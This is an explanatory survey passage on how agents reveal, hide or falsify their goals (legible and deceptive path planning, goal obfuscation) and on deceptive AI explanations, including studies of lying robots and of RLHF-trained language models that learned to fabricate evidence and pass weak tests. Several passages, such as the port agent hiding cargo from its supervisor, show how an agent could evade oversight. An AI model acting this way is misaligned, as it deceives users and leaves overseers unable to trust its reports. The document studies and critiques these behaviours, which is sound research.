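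Experience could also make people's expectations more accurate. Vafa and colleagues note that the way people generalise may change as they learn more about what language models can do. Someone who uses the same model every day may learn where it fails without any explanation. But developers often replace these models, so a person who has learned to double-check a model's arithmetic may keep doing so long after a new version has stopped making those mistakes.

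## How can an agent's actions reveal its goal, or hide it?

The person watching the Fetch robot knows that it has to move a block and is puzzled only by how it does so. Often, though, people can see an agent's actions but don't know its goal, so they have to guess the goal from the first few steps. An agent that can predict their guess can choose steps that make its goal easier or harder to guess, or that lead them to guess the wrong one.

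### Guessing a goal from a few steps

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves one cell at a time, left, right, up or down. It is heading for either a left goal at (−3, 3) or a right goal at (3, 3), each six moves away. An observer knows where both goals are but not which one the robot has. If the robot first moves two cells left, the observer will probably guess the left goal, because those moves would make a trip to the right goal four moves longer.

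To put a number on the guess, we can ask how much longer than necessary the trip would be if the robot were heading for a given goal:

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal.

The smaller the extra cost, the likelier the goal. A common way to make this exact is

P(G | steps so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−β × extra cost of G).

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the robot moved. The sign ∝ means we divide the results by their total so the probabilities add up to 1. This is a *noisy-rational* model, in which the observer expects the agent to prefer short routes but allows for detours, and considers long detours much less likely than short ones.

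After two steps left, the robot is four moves from the left goal and eight from the right. Its route therefore takes 2 + 4 − 6 = 0 extra moves if it is going to the left goal and 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 if it is going to the right. If β = 1 and the observer initially considered the goals equally likely, the left goal has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the right goal a weight of exp(−4), or about 0.018. The observer is then about 98% sure that the robot is going to the left goal.

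| First two steps | Extra cost if heading left | Extra cost if heading right | Belief in the left goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two left | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| One left, one up | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Two up | 0 | 0 | 50% |

All three openings lie on shortest routes to the left goal, so the robot can reveal its goal or hide it in the same number of moves. If the robot goes straight up until it is level with the goals, the observer learns nothing about which goal it is heading for until the robot's fourth move.

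The value of β reflects how efficient the observer expects the robot to be. At β = 0.5, two steps left would make the observer only 88% sure. At β = 0, the observer considers every route equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot's steps reveal nothing about it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive a more general version from Bayes' rule. They sum exp(−cost) over every route from the robot's current position to a goal, and separately over every route from its start to that goal. The ratio of the first sum to the second determines how likely the robot's steps so far would be if it had that goal. Counting only the lowest-cost route in each sum gives the formula above with β = 1.

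The same reasoning works for tasks other than choosing routes, because a planner can calculate the costs. In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner proposed using planners to recognise plans, and in 2010 they published a probabilistic version. Research on deception, including *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), still draws on both papers.

### Clear movements can look odd

A legible movement reveals the agent's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa consider a movement more legible the sooner an observer can confidently infer that goal. In their example, a robot's hand reaches for a green object with a red one nearby. An observer may be unsure for a while which object is the goal if the hand moves straight toward the green one, but can tell much sooner if its path bends away from the red one.

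But someone who already knows that the hand is going for the green object expects it to go straight there, so the bend looks odd to them. Dragan and Srinivasa call the straight movement *predictable* because it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Later work on task planning uses *explicable* for a close idea, but in Dragan and Srinivasa's account the observer is right about how the robot works. They point out that legibility depends on reasoning from actions to a goal, and predictability on reasoning from a goal to actions. Other roboticists had tended to assume that a robot that moved as people expected would also make its intentions clear.

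To produce a legible movement, the planner starts with an ordinary one and keeps adjusting it so that the observer's belief in the right goal rises sooner. Bending the path raises the score, so the planner exaggerates the movement without being explicitly programmed to. Without a limit, it will sometimes bend the path too far, so the planner has a *trust region*, which restricts how far a movement can depart from what people expect.

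Experiments with people new to robots supported both ideas. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found that the two properties can conflict in practice as well as in theory, using three characters, a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested the limit on exaggeration. People found the robot's goal significantly easier to infer when the motion stayed within the trust region, but motion outside it confused them and made them significantly less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

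The formula alone would not have predicted that people become less confident, because if there are only two possible goals, moving further from one either supports the other or makes no difference. People evidently consider other possibilities, such as a malfunctioning robot.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable movement also helped when people worked alongside a physical robot. They performed better, the work went more smoothly, and measures of trust and comfort rose. But a robot has to know what movement each observer considers efficient, and Dragan and Srinivasa call learning this a key challenge. A straight line is a fair guess for a reaching arm, but Sreedharan and colleagues note that most tasks have no obvious default.

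Researchers in task planning usually consider behavior more predictable when fewer ways to finish the task remain. To compare predictability with legibility on the grid, we can assume the observer knows the robot is going to the left goal and count the shortest remaining paths there.

| First two steps | Belief in the left goal, if the observer doesn't know the goal | Cheapest ways to finish, if they do |
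|---|---|---|
| Two left | 98% | 4 |
| One left, one up | 88% | 6 |
| Two up | 50% | 4 |

Going two up is as predictable as going two left, but it reveals nothing about the goal. Going one left and one up reveals a good deal about the goal but is the least predictable of the three. All three openings are explicable, since none wastes a move. A robot meant to help people therefore has to consider whether they already know its goal. Someone who knows the goal and needs to stay out of the way benefits from predictable behaviour, while someone who doesn't know the goal needs legible behaviour first.

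### Observers who can't see everything

The observer on the grid sees every move, so the robot can't hide its goal forever. When the robot stops at (−3, 3), the observer knows where it was going. Many real observers have only a camera in one corridor or a log that records some events, and they may never learn the goal.

*Controlled-observability planning* deals with such observers. The planning problem has four parts: the agent's own model, a set of candidate goals that includes the true one, a set of possible observations, and a rule that gives the observation for each action and the state it leads to. Different actions can produce the same observation. The observer knows all of this except which goal is true, and tries to infer that after the agent has finished.

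The observer reasons as follows:

1. List every state that fits the first observation.
2. After each new observation, take every state on the list and every action the agent could carry out there. Keep the resulting states that would have produced that observation.
3. After the last observation, count the candidate goals that hold in at least one state still on the list.

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) uses this count to define revealing and hiding a goal. A plan that reaches the true goal is *j-legible* if it leaves at most j candidate goals possible, and *k-ambiguous* if it leaves at least k possible. Hiding a goal this way is a form of *obfuscation*, and the other k − 1 goals are decoys.

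Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that manages a port and has to load a red crate onto a ship and take in new cargo. A human supervisor knows what was in the port at the start, but the sensors report only "something was loaded" and "cargo arrived". Suppose the port holds just the red crate at first. If the agent loads the ship before taking in the cargo, the supervisor can work out that the red crate is on the ship, because there was nothing else to load. If the cargo arrives first, the supervisor can't tell which crate the agent loaded. Both plans contain the same actions, so only their order determines whether the supervisor can tell what was loaded.

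The same search can find plans that reveal the goal or plans that hide it. It looks for an efficient way to the true goal while tracking what the observer would think possible, and it accepts a plan only if the number of goals still possible at the end is low enough or high enough. Two routes to the same state can leave the observer with different beliefs, so the search can't keep only the first route it finds to each state, as an ordinary planner might. It starts with a rough record of these beliefs and adds detail if it finds no plan. If no plan leaves k goals possible, the search tries other decoys and then a smaller k.

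An observer can also learn from not seeing the agent. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes an agent in a maze where the observer can see only some cells. At one step, the agent doesn't appear in a cell where it probably would have if it were heading for the middle goal, so the observer's belief in that goal falls. When the true goal is far from the visible cells, the agent may move back and forth in view before it takes a hidden path, so that the observer knows where it is going. When the goal is close, the agent doesn't do this, because the observer will be uncertain for only one more step.

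Counting possible goals ignores how likely each one is. An observer who initially thought one of two goals was 90% likely may still think so after seeing a plan that leaves both possible. That plan counts as ambiguous, but it hides very little. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) instead defines a legible plan as one that brings the observer's probabilities for the goals as close as possible to the truth, taking into account what the observer believed beforehand.

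### Hiding the plan when the goal is known

Sometimes the observer knows the goal and the agent wants to hide how it gets there. In another of the book's examples, a robot has to fetch one of two medical kits and treat a victim, and the observer's sensor shows how many moves the robot has made but not their direction. The first kit is two moves away, with only two routes to it and one from there to the victim. The robot can reach the second kit by many different four-move routes. It should take the first kit if it wants the observer to be able to guess its path, and the second if it wants to hide its path.

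The definitions use the same distances between plans as explicable planning. A plan is *ℓ-diverse* if at least ℓ plans fit the observations and every two of them are at least a distance d apart, so the observer can't guess even roughly what the robot did. For the legible counterpart, at least m plans must fit the observations, with no two more than d apart. Oddly, this second definition requires m to be at least 2, so a plan that the observer could identify exactly doesn't count as legible.

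### An observer who reruns the algorithm

An observer who has the same planning program as the agent can run it once for each candidate goal and see which run produces the observations they received. If the program always gives the same output for the same goal, a plan that seemed to fit several goals may fit only one.

Sreedharan and colleagues get around this by adding randomness. The agent picks a random set of k goals that includes its true one, then picks one of the k at random for the program to treat as the true goal. The program finds observations that fit all k goals, and the agent follows the matching plan that leads to its true goal. An observer who reruns the program can learn only which goal it was given, and that goal is no more likely than the others to be the true one. The observer's chance of naming the true goal is therefore at most 1/k, however much computing power they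 have.

The proof assumes that the goals are independent and that the observer initially thought them equally likely. It also covers only a single plan. Suppose there are six candidate goals and the agent pursues the same one every day, each time leaving it and two random decoys possible. Each decoy has a 2/5 chance of being possible on a given day, so the chance that it is possible on all five days from Monday to Friday is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. By Friday, the observer could probably identify the true goal by noting which one had been possible every day.

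### Informing a partner while hiding from an opponent

An agent may want to reveal its goal to one observer and hide it from another. A footballer who feints past a defender still wants a teammate to know where the ball is going. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extends controlled-observability planning to such cases. The agent tracks what each observer thinks possible and looks for a plan that leaves at least k possible goals from the opponent's perspective and at most j from the partner's.

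An agent can reveal its goal to a partner while hiding it from an opponent only if the two observers receive different information. In the book's example, a truck delivers two packages from two factories. Each factory has two packages, so there are six possible pairs. The opponent can't tell any of the packages apart. The partner has a database that shows which factory each package came from, but not which package it is. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the partner knows exactly which pair it has, while the opponent can't rule out any of the six.

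We can score a plan by the difference between the two counts, divided by the largest difference possible with n goals:

(goals the opponent thinks possible − goals the partner thinks possible) / (n − 1).

Taking both packages from factory A earns a perfect score of (6 − 1)/5 = 1. If the truck has to deliver one package from each factory, the partner can only narrow the pairs down to four, so the score is (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. If both observers had the same sensors and the same initial knowledge, every plan would score zero.

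The agent may also have to tell its partner less than it could, because a clearer signal would help the opponent too. If the goals are again independent and equally likely, a plan that meets both limits guarantees that the opponent has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the goal and the partner has at least a 1/j chance.

### Hiding and misleading

An agent can hide its goal by leaving an observer undecided between two goals, without making them believe anything false, or by misdirecting them. *Deceptive path planning*, which Masters and Sardina introduced in 2017, covers both. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) summarises their distinction between *dissimulation*, which hides what is real, like a lie of omission, and *simulation*, which shows something false, like an outright lie. Obfuscation is a form of dissimulation. Sreedharan and colleagues reserve the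 word "deception" for simulation, in which the agent makes a decoy goal look more likely than the real one.

On the grid, the robot can hide its goal by going up without lengthening its trip, but it has to take a longer route to mislead an observer. For example, if it is heading for the left goal but starts with one step to the right, goes up three and then turns left, the trip takes eight moves instead of six.

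| Moves so far | What the observer believes |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (one right, three up) | 88% sure of the right goal |
| 5 (one left) | 50% for each goal |
| 6 (two left) | 88% sure of the left goal |

By making two extra moves, the robot keeps the observer guessing the wrong goal for half the trip. It can't do this for the whole trip, because the observer can see where it is. The goals are six moves apart, so any cell within two moves of the left goal is at least four from the right one, and the formula always gives the left goal the higher probability there. Researchers call the size of this zone the *radius of maximum probability*. The deception has to end when the robot enters the zone, unless the robot gives up its real goal and stops at the decoy.

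The table also shows that after the fifth move, the observer is exactly as undecided as if the robot had gone straight up, even though it has gone right and come back. The formula counts the moves so far equally against both goals, so they cancel out and only the robot's present position matters. This is implausible, because a real person would probably remember the detour and wonder about it.

A legible robot exaggerates its movement towards its true goal, and a deceptive one exaggerates towards a false goal. In her 2015 thesis, Dragan extended her formalism for legible movement to deception. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) treats exaggeration and ambiguity as two types of deceptive path, and lets one or more agents change how strongly they exaggerate as they move. In its simulations on a 375-by-375 grid, one setting made the agent exaggerate strongly at first,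 then less as it turned towards its true goal.

### When neither goal fits

The observers described so far have a fixed list of goals the agent might have, and they never doubt that list. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* argues that people do doubt it, and that explicability, legibility and predictability fit into a single account only if we allow for this doubt. It adds a possibility called M⁰, meaning "none of the models I have in mind". The observer might turn to M⁰ if the agent seems to have malfunctioned or to be doing something they hadn't thought of. Under M⁰, every possible behaviour has the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random.

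All three kinds of behaviour then depend on the same beliefs:

- Behaviour is explicable to the extent that the observer can attribute it to something other than M⁰.
- It is legible to the extent that the observer gives a high probability to the models with the right goal.
- It is predictable to the extent that the observer gives a high probability to what the agent will actually do next.

We can add M⁰ to the grid, using invented numbers. The observer starts with a 10% belief in M⁰ and a 45% belief in each goal. Any series of steps has a likelihood of 0.05 under M⁰, on the scale where a trip with no detour has a likelihood of 1.

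| Steps so far | Left goal | Right goal | M⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two left | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Two up | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| Six left | 18% | Under 0.1% | 82% |

Going six cells left takes the robot well past the column with the left goal. An observer who considers only the two goals would be 99.8% sure of the left one and would call this path extremely legible. If the observer also considers M⁰, they conclude that the robot is doing something else, much as people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment lost confidence when the robot exaggerated too much.

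The second row shows that behaviour can be explicable without being legible. It doesn't surprise the observer, but either goal explains it equally well. Surprise also depends on what else the agent could have done. If two plans are equally far from the best one, the account predicts that people will find the one with a larger number of better alternatives stranger. According to the paper, user studies support both properties.

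The paper's example is an office robot that can't move upwards or revisit a cell. Its manager thinks it delivers either coffee or mail, but isn't sure those are the only possibilities. To show that it is fetching coffee, the robot takes a path from which it can no longer reach the mail. This would make its goal clear if coffee and mail were the only possible goals. But the path also leads towards a bin that the robot sometimes empties, so the manager can't tell what it is doing.

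*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) explains why earlier research could treat these properties separately. Work on explicability assumed the observer had only one model of the agent, so there was nothing to disambiguate. Work on legibility gave M⁰, the possibility that all of the observer's models are wrong, a probability of zero, so no behavior could be surprising. Neither assumption fits a manager who has several ideas about what a robot is trying to do and knows they may all be wrong.

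### Can the observer tell?

The observer can also use M⁰ as a rough way to notice misdirection. After the robot that feinted to the right has made six moves, the probability of M⁰ is about 7%. It would be about 1% if the robot had reached the same place by going straight up and then one cell left. Unlike the relative odds of the two goals, the probability of M⁰ depends on the whole detour, so the wasted moves keep it higher even after the robot has turned back.

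A figure of 7% proves little. The robot may have avoided a wet patch on the floor, and M⁰ doesn't distinguish between a deceptive agent, a faulty one and one with an errand the observer doesn't know about. Hiding is even harder to notice, because the least suspicious opening in the table, going two up, reveals nothing about the goal. An observer who watches only for odd behaviour may catch an agent that misleads them, but will miss one that hides its goal on a perfectly efficient route. They would need better sensors to learn that goal, or would have to ask.

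The account also leaves out observers who expect deception. It assumes that people have no expectations about whether the agent is modelling them, which avoids an endless series of guesses about guesses. But a defender who has seen the same feint three times may ignore its first step. Some work on deceptive planning now allows for observers who may learn over repeated encounters or, as in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), intervene.

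### Who is the opponent?

Agents sometimes have good reason to hide what they are doing. A hospital robot that carries medicines past visitors shouldn't reveal which patient needs which drug. A company may not want competitors to learn what it is shipping by watching its trucks. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* describes a defender that traps an attacker by concealing information, without ever having to show anything false.

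The harmful uses rely on the same methods. An agent could choose actions that fit its assigned job and another job equally well, so the people responsible for it can't tell which one it is doing. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their preface that agents able to manipulate people's mental models could mislead them in ways far worse than today's deepfakes. They regard targeted advertising on social media as an existing case, because people would be more guarded if they realised the platform was modelling them. They want designers to build agents that understand people's mental models without exploiting those models to cause harm.

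The definitions don't enforce this. The truck's planner takes the labels "partner" and "opponent" as given, and it would work just as well if someone swapped them. In the port, the person with the poor sensors is the agent's own supervisor. If the agent treated the supervisor as an opponent, it would only have to wait for the new cargo before loading the ship. This would take no extra effort and require no lies, and the supervisor would see normal operations without learning which crate had left.

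## When does an explanation deceive, and what can prevent it?

The port agent could keep its supervisor uninformed just by choosing when to load the ship. An agent that explains itself can also mislead people with words. In model reconciliation, the agent searches for corrections to a person's model, and every correction has to agree with the agent's own model. Sreedharan and colleagues treat a lie as a correction that the agent knows to be false, so an agent that lies runs the same search without requiring that agreement.

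Suppose the Fetch tells the person that putting a block down requires a tucked arm. This is false in the robot's own model, but once the person believes it, they can't think of a valid plan shorter than the robot's four steps. The false correction passes the same test for a complete explanation as the true one (moving requires a tucked arm), and it is just as short. The difference shows only later, because the person now thinks the robot could drive with its arm out and tuck it on arrival.

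### From explaining to persuading

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati show how dropping the conditions on an explanation can turn it into a lie. An honest explanation justifies a plan π by moving the person's model M_h^R towards the agent's own model M^R. A lie moves the person's model towards some other model, or changes it without aiming at any particular model.

| Process | Inputs | What the corrections may contain |
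|---|---|---|
| Explanation | ⟨M^R, M_h^R, π⟩ | Only what agrees with the agent's own model |
| Lie of omission | ⟨∅, M_h^R, π⟩ | Denials of things that are in the agent's own model |
| Lie of commission | ⟨any model, M_h^R, π⟩ | Anything, including inventions |
| Persuasion | ⟨M_h^R, π⟩ | Anything, in support of any plan |

In this table, a "lie of omission" is an outright denial, such as a robot claiming to lack an ability it has. The phrase usually means leaving something out, which is harder to judge.

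In one example, a robot is in a damaged building, and its supervisor, Dave, asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans a roundabout route through a pump room, although Dave's blueprint shows direct ways in from the engine room. To explain the route honestly, the robot has to tell him about rubble in two places. It could instead claim that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, or that rubble blocks that door. Either lie would satisfy Dave with one correction instead of two.

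In all of these cases the robot's route really is the best one, but persuasion doesn't require even that. The robot that breaks light bulbs to darken a room could say that the blinds are jammed and the switch is faulty, and its plan would look optimal even if its own model contained a better one.

An agent that can lie has more options to search through. Suppose the agent's model consists of 12 statements, and the person's contains nine of them and nothing else. An honest agent can correct the person's model by adding any of the three missing statements, which gives 2³ = 8 sets of corrections to consider. An agent that may keep or drop any of the 12 statements has 2¹² = 4,096 versions of the model to consider, and more if it can invent new statements. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier. That is true if the agent examines every option, but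 an agent that tries the smallest sets of corrections first can stop as soon as one works. In Dave's building, it would find a lie that takes one correction before trying any pair of true corrections.

The larger search isn't much of a barrier in practice either. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest shortcuts such as allowing only denials, favouring changes that could plausibly have happened to the task, or asking a language model for related objects and actions to invent.

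### When leaving something out misleads

According to Chakraborti and Kambhampati, an agent of this kind lies only if someone programs it to, except that when it gives a minimal explanation, it knowingly leaves some of the person's mistakes uncorrected.

Leaving out a fact is often harmless. After Dave hears about the two piles of rubble, he learns that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to add that rubble blocks that way too. Dave was missing a fact, but it would not have changed his opinion of the route. The omission would matter more if he had sent a medic towards the gap in the wall before asking. The robot would have said the same thing in both cases, so we can't tell from its words alone whether the explanation was misleading.

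Leaving out a fact is ordinary brevity if the person, on learning it, would still accept the agent's decision and would not change any decision of their own. The definition of a minimally complete explanation covers only the first condition. The definition of a monotonic explanation goes further by requiring that the plan still look right as the person learns more, but it also takes no account of the person's own decisions. In Dave's building, an equally short explanation was also monotonic, so the robot could have avoided the second conversation without giving a longer explanation.

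The agent can also choose among explanations of the same length. People care about some corrections more than others, and an agent with information about these preferences can pick the corrections they will find most agreeable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether it may do so even when a less agreeable explanation would be more valid, but leave the question open.

An agent that asks a person questions before explaining can use the answers to leave out anything the person wouldn't have thought to ask about. Chakraborti and Kambhampati find this worrying but "perfectly legitimate" by the usual standards for a good explanation.

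Tailoring an explanation to what a person already knows clearly isn't legitimate in this invented case. A garage's software recommends a part for £400 when one for £150 would do. It asks the customer whether she has had this repair before. If she has, it compares the two parts and defends its choice. If she hasn't, it tells her only that the old part is worn out. Every statement is true and the question seems polite, but she would have refused the expensive part had she known about the cheaper one.

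This looks like an honest explanation in the formalism. The software's own model may count lost profit as a cost, which would make the expensive part optimal in that model. Model reconciliation checks whether a plan is best by the agent's standards, so an explanation can pass that check and still cheat a customer whose goals differ from the agent's. The omission test gives the right answer here because it depends on what the customer would accept.

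### Lying for the good of the team

Sreedharan and colleagues describe two reasons a cooperative agent might lie. It might shape a teammate's beliefs so that the teammate does something more useful, or it might tell a white lie when the true explanation would take too long to give or follow. During a rescue, for example, the few seconds spent explaining over the radio could matter.

Bluffing also seems to be permissible to some degree in some settings. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on negotiation, says the answer depends on whether there is an invitation of trust. It adds that this varies between cultures and that people may expect different things of an AI negotiator than of a human one. A rescue team clearly invites trust, so it is an odd first example to use in arguing that AI may lie.

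Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked people recruited online what they thought of such lies. Participants imagined searching a building for earthquake victims with one teammate, and considered three ways of managing that teammate:

- **Shaping a belief.** They falsely report that an area has already been searched and is clear, so that the teammate goes elsewhere.
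- **A white lie.** They say that a door is blocked, because listing all the rubble that really explains their route would take longer.
- **Blocking the way.** They need to get through a locked door and have no key, so they obstruct the teammate's path to make the teammate unlock it.

For each, they rated on a five-point scale whether this was fine given that it helped the team or explained the route more effectively. They then rated whether it was still fine if the teammate would probably find out. The explanation in a seventh question, that the two halves of the map weren't connected, was true but had played no part in the planning.

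In the first group, 49 people had a human teammate. In the second, 50 people judged a robot that treated its human teammate in these ways. In the third, 48 people had a robot teammate.

People were split over shaping a teammate's beliefs, regardless of which group they were in or whether the teammate would find out. They were more receptive to the white lie, and about 60% approved of telling it to a robot. When they heard that the teammate would learn of the lie, approval disappeared in the other two groups but not in the group asked about a robot. About 60% also approved of blocking a robot's way, but people were ambivalent about blocking a human's.

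The most popular explanation was one that was true but that the agent hadn't used to make its decision. With a human teammate, only 15% of participants objected to it and more than half approved. The paper reports that support was 10% higher when a robot gave the explanation and 20% higher when a robot received it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that explanations reconstructed after the fact could count as lies, since the agent never used the model it communicates.

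Chakraborti and Kambhampati overstate their survey results when they conclude that the public is positive about lying for the greater good, at least when nobody will find out. Across the scenarios, opinion was split between strong approval and strong disapproval, and it leaned clearly towards approval only when the one deceived was a robot. Participants also read that the deception would help, which is what a critic would doubt. They either took the part of the deceiver or judged from outside, and none had to imagine being deceived, so the survey doesn't show whether anyone would accept an agent that lied to them.

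### The argument against

The false report about the searched area works only if the robot that lied then searches that area. If it breaks down on the way, one team member will believe an unsearched area is clear when someone may be in it. Sreedharan and colleagues make a similar point about faulty sensors and overlooked factors. They add that people may judge a teammate that lied much more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

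The benefit is also the agent's own estimate. An agent that lies for the good of the team has decided what is good for the team, predicted how a person will react, and hidden the information that person would need to disagree. That person is also the most likely to notice anything the agent's model leaves out.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, which once explicitly encouraged doctors to deceive patients. A Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a patient had no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Support for this view has since fallen among both doctors and patients.

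Deceiving people, even for their own good, can undermine consent. A patient who doesn't know the facts, for example, can't meaningfully agree to a treatment. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), an English case, a surgeon was held liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation had she known. An AI agent could ask for consent in advance by warning people that it may sometimes mislead them for their own good. Chakraborti and Kambhampati think designers should either do this or avoid deception. But anyone who remembers the warning has a reason to doubt every later explanation, including the true ones.

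Placebos, perhaps the best example of a useful deception, raise the same difficulty. They work only while patients trust their doctors, and each deception that patients discover erodes that trust. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this "cumulative harm". A white lie that saves ten seconds on the radio may lose more time than it saves if the commander spends a minute checking the next ten reports. The original papers offer no way to measure this harm, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati accept that deception over repeated encounters is hard to justify without one.

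Another difference weakens the comparison between medicine and working with machines. A patient ideally recovers and stops depending on the doctor, but people who work with an AI system every day may never stop depending on it.

### How well do false explanations work?

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a false explanation persuades people more than a bare false claim. They had 1,192 people rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could change their rating. One group saw only the label, while the other also saw an explanation for it. About half of the labels were wrong.

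GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing "This is true because..." or "This is false because..." for each statement. The researchers ranked the results automatically and kept a small selection, so people saw some of the better ones.

| Effect on ratings of headlines | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a false explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

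A wrong label caused most of the harm, and adding an explanation increased that harm by a little under half. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who said they knew a lot about a topic were, if anything, slightly easier to convince that a false headline was true.

False explanations were less persuasive when the reason, even if true, didn't support the conclusion. Bad logic lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points but had no significant effect on belief in true ones. (One sentence in the paper describes the first effect as an increase, but the figures and the heading show a decrease.) Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. This offers limited protection, because a liar can invent facts and still keep the logic sound.

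The claim in the title, that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, is less secure. Danry and colleagues measured persuasion by how far people moved their ratings. Someone who already believes a true headline can move much further when the system disagrees with them than when it agrees. False explanations would therefore tend to look more persuasive even if people found both kinds equally credible. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison. The comparison in the table is better evidence because they randomly assigned who saw explanations.

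The trivia questions also contain at least one error. In one printed example, "The black box in a plane is black" counts as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it counts as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was correct, even though the researchers say that each of them had checked the facts independently.

### Misleading people without a model of them

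GPT-3 gave false reasons because the researchers asked for them, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for misleading explanations that nobody had requested. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People judge a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and training then adjusts the model to produce answers with higher predicted scores.

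The researchers trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People then judged the models' answers to 250 problems from before and after the training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

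| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: predicted judgements of answers and arguments | 6.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, people approved of its answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. When answering questions about the passages, both the trained and untrained versions made up evidence. The untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version's arguments were consistent, with convincing statistics and well-chosen quotations. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate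 parts, so the students had to rely on their tests, and many wrong programs passed every test a student wrote.

Deception arises differently here than in the planning literature, where an agent estimates M_h^R and works out which false correction would change it as intended. These models weren't given an estimate of what readers believed or told to mislead them. Training kept whatever raised the score, including the kinds of error that readers miss most often. In the programming task, the score came from two easy tests rather than from people. The tests were chosen because students tend to write easy tests, and the resulting programs also got past tests that the model had never seen.

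The experiment can't rule out that the models may have learned some representation of human weaknesses. But a system's explanations can exploit the listener's mistakes even if no designer builds a model of the listener. For example, training alone can shape explanations to exploit the listener's habit of reading quickly.

The size of the effect depends on the conditions. Readers had three minutes for passages of around 5,000 tokens, too little time to read them carefully, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small by current standards, and the study doesn't show how often larger ones behave this way or how people would do with an hour to read.

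Whether the models were lying depends partly on how we define lying. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that most definitions rest on belief and intention, which are hard to apply to language models. We can compare what a planning agent communicates with the statements in M^R, but a language model contains no such list. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for a model's beliefs by asking it a neutral question three times and then two related ones. It treats the answers as a belief only if they agree, and a contradictory statement can then count as a lie. Otherwise, the benchmark doesn't count the model as lying, however misleading its statement is.

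Other definitions don't depend on finding a stored belief. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli propose a functional definition of deception for learning agents in games. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement that is selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no effort to make it true. The fabricated statistics come close to meeting this definition if we count a higher training score as a benefit. Which definition applies makes little difference to someone relying on the answer.

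### Allowing only true statements

The most direct safeguard is to restore the condition that lying removes, which is that every correction in an explanation must agree with the agent's own model. This is easy with a planning agent, because a program can compare the two and reject any correction that disagrees. Such a check would stop Dave's robot from denying that the door exists.

The rule would not stop the garage's software, whose statements were all true. It also doesn't help when the agent's own model is wrong, because the agent would then pass on its mistake unintentionally. Letting people reject corrections helps with such mistakes. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant used in a firefighting example. To justify a plan, it told a commander that she had to alert the fire chief before sending out rescuers and before sending out large engines. She accepted the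 first correction and rejected the second, and RADAR changed its own model and planned again. This works for a commander who knows the job better than the software does, but a new recruit would probably have accepted both corrections.

People can also ask about omissions. *Truthful AI* uses the term "truthfulness amplification" for asking a truthful system whether something it said earlier was misleading. Dave could ask, "Did you leave out anything that would change where I send people?" But the method assumes the system is already truthful, and one that had learned to please him might say no.

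### Testing the stated reason

The loan test can expose some lies. If a loan was refused for lack of collateral, providing collateral should change the decision. Suppose Dave's robot says it is avoiding the engine room door because rubble blocks it. If that is the reason, the robot should use the door whenever it is clear. An inspector who runs the robot's planner with the door clear would find that the robot still goes through the pump room, so the rubble can't be the reason.

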